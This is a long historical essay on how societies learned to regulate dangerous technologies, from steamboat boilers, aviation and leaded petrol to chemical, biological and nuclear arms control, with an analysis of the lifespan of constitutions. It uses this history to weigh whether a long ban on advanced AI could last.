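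Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required two inspections a year but set no standard for passing one. Inspectors earned their living from $5 fees paid by boat owners, so a strict inspector could expect to lose business. Inspectors usually just looked at the boiler, and its appearance revealed little about its strength.

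In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a second law that corrected these faults. It created a federal inspection service whose inspectors no longer depended on owners' fees. Every year they pumped water into each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would fail before it was full of steam. They also licensed engineers and could order repairs at any time. A passenger steamer could not get its licence or other papers until it complied with the law.

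Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how many people had travelled on the western rivers each year, and how far, so that they could calculate the risk. Explosions killed an average of 27 people per 100 million person-miles in 1825–37, nine in 1839–52 and three in 1853–60. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, so they fitted an equation:

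log(explosion rate) = a + b × year + c × age of the boats + d × crowding + e × law

The last variable is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards. The estimate of e was −1.05, so the rate after the law was about 35% of what the other factors would predict. A similar variable for the 1838 law had no significant effect. Boats had been getting safer since at least 1825, as mechanics made many small improvements, and the weak 1838 law did not noticeably speed this up.

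This calculation probably overstates the effect of the 1852 law slightly. Pumps that kept working at the dock and glass gauges that showed the water level came into wide use around 1850. When Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, explosions were 77% rarer than expected in 1853 but only 42% rarer in 1860. Part of the law's effect may have been to speed up improvements that were already coming.

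Government inspection did not prevent the worst disaster either. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a legal capacity of 376, left Memphis with more than 2,200 people aboard, many of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons. Army officers had crowded the soldiers onto the boat, which had a hastily patched boiler. Its boilers exploded and more than 1,500 people died.

### The same machine on land

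Federal inspectors had no authority over a boiler in a sawmill. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that 170 boiler explosions had killed 259 people in the United States in 1880. Insurance companies did some of the inspecting that the government did on the rivers. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that inspectors found 178,992 defects in insured boilers in 1915, about 22,000 of them dangerous.

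But owners did not have to buy insurance. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes the same weakness in Britain. In 1870 private inspectors covered less than a fifth of the country's boilers, probably the better-kept ones. If an owner ignored a warning, the insurer could only cancel the policy, and some boilers exploded after losing their cover. In the 1860s, two government departments each argued that the other was responsible for the problem.

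In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon adopted detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code, dated 1914 and published in 1915. Some boiler manufacturers objected to its pressure limits, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes one who accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. The code had legal force only where a state adopted it. Washington State had no boiler law until 1951, but 49 of the 50 states eventually adopted at least parts of the code.

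Boilers and other pressure vessels killed 12 people in the United States in 2001, according to ACHR News (2002). The death rate per person was about 1/120 of the rate in 1880, even though the later count includes more kinds of equipment. The code doesn't explain the whole decline, because electric motors had replaced steam engines in most factories. But the country still had a very large number of boilers in 2001.

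### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation has the best record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world will die in an accident or attack. newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024) gives their results by period.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
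| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of 39, roughly halving every decade. The yearly rate of improvement did not slow, although each further gain was harder to make (Fortune, 2025). Flying became safer in every group of countries, but it is still more than 30 times as dangerous in the poorest group as in the richest.

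Investigators found out why planes crashed, and other airlines could use what they learned. In 1954 two planes of the first jet airliner model, the Comet, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. British investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the fuselage split. They concluded that the strain of repeated flights had cracked the metal, and aircraft makers everywhere changed how they designed and tested cabins. Under international rules first adopted in 1951, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

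A reporting system lets airlines learn from mistakes that don't cause a crash. In December 1974 a TWA crew misread its instructions, descended too early on the way to an airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation usually escape a penalty.

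Regulators make the lessons compulsory. Before an airliner can be certified to carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy it is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. If a flaw appears later, the regulator can order every owner to fix it or stop flying. Barnett attributes most of the improvement to technology, such as systems that warn pilots of an approaching aircraft. After crashes, regulators required airlines to fit many of these devices, so his explanation is compatible with one that credits regulation.

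The large number of flights also helps. Airlines operate more than 35 million a year, so a fault that destroyed one flight in a million would cause a crash about every ten days, which nobody could overlook. A fault that destroyed one flight in a billion would take nearly 30 years to appear, on average, so accidents teach people very little about failures that rare.

### Medicines, lead, asbestos and the ozone layer

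In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had checked the drug's flavour but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, and in 1938 Congress made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

That law gave Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, the power to keep thalidomide off the American market from 1960. The sedative caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 the scandal led Congress to require that drugs be proven effective as well as safe, and that the agency explicitly approve them. The earlier disaster had made the thalidomide disaster smaller, at least in the United States, which had learned from it. In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died after taking cough syrups,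 some of which contained diethylene glycol.

The danger of leaded petrol was equally visible at the start. In 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after convulsions and hallucinations caused by the lead additive. Sales stopped for about a year, then resumed after a government committee found no proof that ordinary exhaust harmed the public. For the next 40 years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the additive's safety. The American government began to cut the lead in petrol in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

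Other countries took longer, and 117 still used leaded petrol early this century, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in 2021. The United Nations estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

Controlling asbestos took even longer. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned in 1898 that its sharp dust was injuring workers' lungs. Britain introduced dust controls for some factories in 1931 but did not ban all asbestos until 1999. Asbestos cancers typically appear 20 to 50 years after exposure. By the time doctors could count the victims in one generation of workers, the next had been exposed too, and builders had put asbestos into millions of homes and schools.

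Governments acted much sooner to protect the ozone layer, and took some measures before anyone had seen the damage. The United States banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, four years after chemists warned of the danger and seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The 1987 treaty came 13 years after the warning, and rich countries stopped nearly all production of the chemicals by 1996.

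### Are the delays getting shorter?

The table compares these histories. "Effective control" is the date of a rule or ban strong enough to prevent most of the harm in that place. Choosing that date is partly a matter of judgement.

| Technology | First documented harm | First binding national rule | Effective control | Lag from harm to effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1816 | 1838 | 1852 | 36 years |
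| Asbestos, UK | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | 101 years |
| Aviation, US | 1908 | 1926 | 1958 | 50 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1924 | 1973 | 1996 | 72 years |
| Leaded petrol, worldwide | 1924 | – | 2021 | 97 years |
| Untested medicines, US | 1937 | 1938 | 1962 | 25 years |
| Ozone-depleting gases, rich countries | 1974 (warning) | 1978 | 1996 | 22 years |

The two most recent dangers have the shortest lags, but this is partly because they are recent. By 2026, a danger first documented in 1974 could have a lag of at most 52 years. The table also leaves out any danger that governments have yet to control, such as PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. Their manufacturers had evidence of toxicity in the 1960s, and the United States set its first national limits for them in drinking water in 2024.

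The dates are also debatable. Aviation safety improved gradually, and 1958 is only the year Congress created a single agency with broad power over it. The lag for medicines shrinks to one year if 1938 counts as effective control, and grows to 61 years if the table starts with the contaminated antitoxin that killed 13 children in St. Louis in 1901. If the first row covered all boilers, its lag would be at least 99 years, from 1816 to 1915.

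These seven cases were chosen because their histories are well known, so they cannot establish a trend over two centuries. The type of harm explains the lags better than the date does. Explosions, crashes and sudden poisonings took 25 to 50 years to control, while lead and asbestos, which injure people slowly, took 72 years or more.

### What the successes had in common

Societies learn more easily from fast, visible harm because people can see what caused it. Nobody doubted that a boiler had killed the passengers of the *Moselle*, but lead lowered children's intelligence slightly across whole countries, and no parent could see it happen. One technology's harm can be more visible than another's even when both are equally deadly. Langlois and colleagues found that steamboat explosions killed people at about the same rate per mile as American cars did for most of the twentieth century, but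 a burst boiler could kill a hundred people in front of a crowd.

To control a deadly technology, a society needs to understand how it kills. Inspectors in 1838 knew that boilers exploded, but they couldn't tell a sound boiler from a weak one until they had a pressure test. In 1974, chemists could explain the reactions by which CFCs would destroy ozone, which partly made up for the lack of visible damage.

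Dangerous products are easier to give up when there is a cheap alternative. Spray cans worked well with other gases, and the chemical industry developed substitute refrigerants during the 1980s and 1990s. But an alternative may not be enough. Refiners could have added alcohol to petrol instead of lead from the beginning, but companies could not patent alcohol or earn as much from it.

A few powerful firms can block a rule, but they can also speed it up when their interests change. According to Olson's theory, industries with a few large firms should be the hardest to regulate, because small groups organise easily. Leaded petrol fits the theory, since General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont controlled the additive and could pay for research and lobbying. But General Motors turned against lead in the 1970s because lead ruined the catalytic converters it was fitting to meet new pollution rules.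 DuPont was also the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, and it began to support international limits on them in 1986, once it expected to sell the replacements. Some steamboat owners supported the 1852 law, which spared them the inspection fees and dropped a clause that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 346 people in total. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software that automatically pushed the nose down. On both flights a single faulty reading of the wing's angle triggered the software, which kept forcing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

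Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development without fully explaining the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It had also left the software out of the pilots' manual, in part to avoid expensive simulator training that would have made the plane harder to sell. The FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing employees, so Boeing paid the people who approved much of the MAX, just as boat owners in 1838 paid the inspectors who judged their boilers.

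Delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer. The agency had too few specialists to check every part of a modern airliner. It also let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though its analysts estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA told pilots how to respond while Boeing rewrote the software. China was the first major country to ground the MAX after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

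The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then, and two had crashed, killing everyone aboard. That is a risk of about one in 250,000 per boarding, which is worse than the world average for 1968–77. Both crashes happened in 2018–2022, when the average risk was the lowest ever. An average can therefore keep improving even when a new product is as dangerous as those of half a century earlier.

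The United States kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once, and pilots had to train in a simulator. A law passed in December 2020 required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who work on its behalf. It also set a two-year deadline after which new designs would need a modern system for alerting crews. Boeing missed the deadline for two versions of the MAX, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

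In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and accident investigators later blamed both Boeing's training and supervision and the FAA's weak oversight. In 2025 the FAA extended Boeing's authority to do certification work by three years, raised the limit to 42 a month, and again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for its own planes. After production has grown for several years, it will be clearer whether these decisions reflect a restored safety culture or fading memories.

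Aviation's reporting systems can also fail when nobody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 times since late 2021 that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near the airport.

### A general skill, or the same lesson again?

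The United States and Britain regulated boilers separately for each group of owners, even though the machines had the same weaknesses. After its 1852 rules, the United States waited until 1911 to require federal inspection of locomotive boilers, and the states took even longer to agree on rules for factories. Britain regulated boilers on trains in 1840 and on passenger steamships in 1851. Its 1882 law for boilers on land only required an inquiry after an explosion. These delays are evidence against a general skill at controlling dangerous machines, which should have led the United States to extend the 1852 rules to other boilers within a few years.

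Knowledge and methods do spread, though. Invention & Technology traces the Food and Drug Administration and the FAA back to the steamboat laws, which established that the federal government could regulate private business to save lives. The boiler code has grown from 114 pages to more than 16,000, and by ASME's count, 12 of its volumes cover parts for nuclear power plants. Railways and hospitals have copied aviation's confidential reporting. A government facing a new danger today can choose from inspections, licences, safety tests and compulsory recalls instead of inventing its own methods, as Congress had to in the 1830s.

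Societies have therefore become better at governing dangerous technology in a limited sense. They have better tools than they had two centuries ago, but they usually wait for a new disaster before using them on a new technology. The tools also need upkeep. In 2017, more than a century after engineers had written the code, a corroded pressure vessel exploded at a box factory in St. Louis and killed four people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) lists inspection and regulation among the key issues.

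The historical record supports a long delay of AI less strongly than the fall in deaths suggests. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safe while people were using them, so a complete ban on advanced AI would remove a source of lessons, because there would be no accidents to investigate. Weaker systems would still fail, and regulators could learn something about stronger ones from those failures. But a single failure of a sufficiently powerful technology could be too large to recover from, as a nuclear war might be, and any lessons would come too late. The protection of the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for preventing such a failure, because governments began to act on a prediction. Even with an exact explanation of the threat and reasonably cheap substitutes for the chemicals causing it, they took 13 years to agree on a treaty.

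## Have societies become better at controlling weapons of mass destruction?

Governments can't learn to control weapons of mass destruction by trial and error, as they did with boilers, because one large failure could kill millions. They have still made progress. Inspectors have verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that governments declared, and the world has far fewer nuclear warheads than in 1986. But biological weapons have never had an inspectorate, and since 2020 the United States and Russia have lost most of the system that limited their nuclear forces.

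### Chemical weapons

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened cylinders in their own trenches and let the wind carry about 160 tonnes of chlorine towards the enemy. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* explains that this got around the ban because the Germans fired no projectiles. The other major armies soon used gas too. DIIS's *One hundred years of chemical weapons* puts gas casualties for the war at 1.3 million, including more than 90,000 deaths.

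The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, whatever the method of delivery. But states could still make and store it, many reserved the right to retaliate with it, and no one was responsible for investigating violations. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. In the 1980s Iraq used it against Iran on a scale not seen since the First World War. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* argues that Iraq's attacks showed the world was unable to investigate or respond, and that they gave new urgency to treaty negotiations that had made little progress since the 1970s.

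The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Members may not make or possess chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) present. The treaty treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in an amount that suits that purpose. A government therefore can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison or a new way to spread it.

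The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved more than most disarmament agreements. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023, OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last declared munition, 11 years after the country's extended deadline. Only four countries were then outside the treaty.

The inspectors could count only the weapons that governments declared or that they found themselves. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces later dropped chlorine from helicopters, and investigators also held the government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in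 destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that the new authorities are still helping to destroy the chemical weapons it left behind. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

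In the war in Ukraine, the OPCW has found the tear gas CS in samples Ukrainian officials collected at the front. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine had not asked the OPCW to identify who had used the gas, but Dutch and German intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that Russian troops were using chemical agents widely, including chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself.

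Even so, chemical weapons have killed far fewer people in Syria and Ukraine than they did in 1915–18. Better treaties don't fully explain this. Gas is less useful against soldiers with masks, and armies give up a weapon more readily when they have others that work better. Treaties also couldn't eliminate the raw materials. Factories made more than 59 million tonnes of chlorine in 2012, mostly for industrial uses, and an attacker needs very little of it.

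Governments did learn from their failures, though. The 1925 protocol covered gas released from cylinders, which the 1899 declaration had missed, and the 1993 convention added inspections. This took almost a century and depended on chemical weapons having many visible victims.

### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for every country that joined. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons, but it didn't provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the council's permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

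The Soviet government helped to write the convention banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1974 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made only medicines and vaccines. The whole programme was probably the largest of its kind in history. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

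In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause of the outbreak in 1992. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

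Accidents on this scale had led to better rules for boilers and medicines. But the Soviet government controlled the evidence of this accident, so other countries learned little from it for more than a decade.

Governments then spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some merit, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a small sample can produce a large stock within weeks. The convention still has no inspectors and only a handful of staff, while the OPCW has several hundred staff.

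No country is known to have used biological weapons in a war since 1945, which suggests that the norm against using them is strong. It may also reflect how hard it is to infect an enemy without infecting one's own side. The history is much weaker evidence that governments can control these weapons, because for nearly 20 years other governments could not establish that the Soviet Union, a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, was breaking the treaty on an enormous scale.

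### Nuclear weapons

The number of nuclear warheads fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a drop of 83%. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, note that officials often credit recent arms control for the decline, although most of it happened in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier.

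The number of usable nuclear warheads has risen every year since 2017, though only by 5% overall. It grew from a low of 9,272 to 9,745 by the start of 2026, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China, which is expanding its arsenal fastest, has about 620 warheads, and the American government expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the world total, which includes retired warheads, will soon start rising too.

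Governments have done better at limiting the number of nuclear states. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. Today nine countries have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avoid, so his figure is not a fair estimate of what would have happened without new policies. But many countries, including Sweden, Switzerland and South Korea, considered or started weapons programmes and then stopped.

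The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped by sending inspectors into civilian nuclear plants. The inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so governments agreed on rules that let them visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the rules. American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build their own bombs. However, the treaty is under strain. The states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The 2026 conference to review the treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed text.

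### What followed New START

The New START treaty took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Each country's inspectors could visit the other's nuclear bases at short notice, and the two governments regularly exchanged data on their missiles and bombers.

Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty's limits did. The United States and Russia stopped them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the limits. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that American officials saw no sign of a Russian build-up beyond the limits, but for three years in a row they could not confirm that Russia was obeying the limit on warheads.

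The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for another year, and President Donald Trump called this "a good idea" but never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia then said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The United States wanted a new treaty that included China and also covered Russia's short-range weapons. China refused to take part, arguing that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first.

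On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), though Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut first. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, as Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports. The three countries have held a formal dialogue with Britain and France since 2010. It has produced nothing tangible on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting is better than none, but it doesn't replace inspections.

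The restraint on nuclear testing could be the next to end. North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, although the treaty banning all tests has never taken effect. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

### Landmines and the fear of invasion

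Landmines are not weapons of mass destruction, but the treaty against them shows that a norm can weaken when fear of war returns. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them or comes too close. More than 160 countries joined, and they destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They argued that Russia had become much more dangerous and that they needed every available means of defence. Ukraine, already at war with Russia, announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for this.

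Only about 3% of members left, so the treaty did not collapse. But of the eight members that had a land border with Russia, five withdrew, Ukraine suspended its obligations, and only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus stayed in fully. The five that left are democracies with capable governments, and they gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. They left because they no longer felt as safe as they had when they accepted the ban.

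The treaty still required the countries that left to do so openly, and Norway's decision to stay shows that fear alone does not determine whether a country leaves. Even so, the number of countries that sign a ban is a poor measure of its strength, because many of them may never have expected to need the weapon.

### A false alarm in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet satellites watching American missile bases. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard.

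A siren sounded, and a screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Within minutes it reported four more launches. If the missiles were real, they would arrive in about half an hour, and Soviet leaders would have less time than that to decide whether to fire back.

Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. The ground radars showed nothing, but they could not yet have detected missiles that far away. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were about even. Then he waited until it was clear that no missiles were coming.

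Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the glow of rocket engines. Engineers changed the system to reduce the risk of the same mistake. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook during the alarm, and the public did not hear about the incident until the 1990s.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thinks popular accounts go too far when they claim, as they often do, that Petrov saved the world single-handedly. Soviet commanders, he argues, would probably have waited for the radars to confirm an attack before launching anything. If Podvig is right, the system had another safeguard, but it would have had to work within minutes, among frightened people who already believed that the United States might attack.

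### Luck or skill?

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker sees the record as grounds for confidence. The world has cut its nuclear arsenals by about 85%, ended most atmospheric nuclear testing, and survived both Cold War brinkmanship and the rule of Stalin and Mao. He still lists nuclear war among the threats that are "nowhere near being solved", but he argues that people have made progress on such problems before and can do so again.

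In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess is also hopeful that global governance will improve, partly because international law and institutions have grown since 1920. But he is less impressed by the nuclear record and thinks it misleading to say that people "control" nuclear weapons, because machine faults, human errors and political misjudgements have several times brought the world close to a large-scale launch.

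The length of the peace provides some evidence, but less than it seems to. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear use is p in every year, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − p)^81. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which so long a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

| Yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
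|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

The record makes annual risks well above 3.6% hard to believe, but it is weak evidence for choosing between smaller ones. Someone who thought in 1945 that annual risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now consider the lower one only about twice as likely as the higher. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% as confidently as one above 3.6% would take about 3,000 years without nuclear use.

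The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it was much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in 1995. The 3.6% limit is therefore best read as a limit on the average risk, and the risk today could be well above or below it.

*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* points out that nobody would be alive to look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the fact that none has happened tells us little about how likely one was. This extreme form of survivorship bias matters a great deal for estimates of the risk of human extinction, but much less for the calculation above, because most uses of nuclear weapons would leave plenty of people to record them.

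Near misses are also evidence, but people disagree about how to interpret them. Suppose there were ten serious ones. If each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all ten would be about 35%. Even if each had a 25% chance, the figure would be about 6%. Ten escapes are therefore good evidence that a typical near miss had less than a 50% chance of leading to nuclear use, but they don't show that the risk was low.

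The best evidence of skill is that some governments fixed what had gone wrong. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack, and the Air Force later built a separate site for tests. Luck also played a part, since nobody had planned for an officer as sceptical as Petrov to receive the 1983 alarm.

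Some of this success is also due to the nature of nuclear weapons. Bess notes that building them takes rare materials and large factories, which are fairly easy to detect, and that only states have had them so far. Engineered microbes and advanced AI may be much easier to make and hide. Handling nuclear weapons tolerably well therefore does not show that societies could handle these technologies.

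### Which way is control moving?

The table compares the year of the Cuban missile crisis with 2015, when New START was working fully, and with the end of 2026.

| | 1962 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Direct line between Washington and Moscow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Binding limits on American and Russian long-range warheads | No | Yes | No |
| Inspections of each other's nuclear bases | No | Yes | No |
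| International inspectors for chemical weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| International inspectors for biological weapons | No | No | No |

Governments are better equipped to control weapons of mass destruction than they were in 1962. They know how to count missiles, test soil for nerve agents and find hidden nuclear work, and they have much more experience handling crises. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India struck bases that probably had nuclear roles, but SIPRI reports that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. The norm against using nuclear weapons has survived every war since 1945.

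Control of these weapons has mostly weakened since 2015. Inspections and limits have been lost, and governments have become more secretive. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational warheads in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and no longer disclose its size. This secrecy makes rivals more likely to plan for the worst.

The OPCW has survived disputes between its members because it has its own staff, budget and routine. New START depended on two rival governments renewing their consent, so its inspections were most at risk when mistrust made them most useful. The technical skill to carry out inspections still exists, and a new treaty could restore them quickly. But that skill is of little use if a government won't let inspectors in, and it will eventually be lost as inspectors without work retire.

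Rare disasters are also a poor source of lessons. Unlike airlines, nuclear planners have only a few dozen known alarms and crises to study, many of which governments kept secret for years. There has been no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. A change that doubled the risk of nuclear war from 0.5% to 1% a year would probably go unnoticed for decades, because the most likely result in either case is no nuclear war. Officials could neglect a safeguard without seeing any consequence, or keep an ineffective one and believe it worked.

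Bess thinks governments could build a much stronger system of global control by about 2150, through small reforms that accumulate over generations. He also accepts that the world's institutions could be roughly the same then as they are now. The nuclear record fits both possibilities. American and Soviet inspectors first visited each other's missile bases in 1988, after four decades of rivalry, and the visits stopped in 2020.

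## Can a ban or a safety rule last for centuries?

Mutual inspections of missile bases lasted about three decades, longer than most national constitutions. Delaying advanced AI for 200 years would require a ban and enforcement agencies that lasted several times as long as those inspections. A few restraints on technology have held for about two centuries, at least on paper, but none had to withstand rival states competing for a prize as large as advanced AI.

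### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are a useful test because their drafters usually want them to last and make them harder to change than ordinary laws. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. It treats a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's own amendment rules. Of the 792 constitutions, 192 were still in force, and leaving them out would have made constitutions look too short-lived. The study therefore used survival analysis to include the years these had already lasted.

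Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and ten in Africa. Governments have not become better at making constitutions last. The average lifespan fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years afterwards, and the decline remained after adjusting for coups, lost wars, national wealth and the age of the state.

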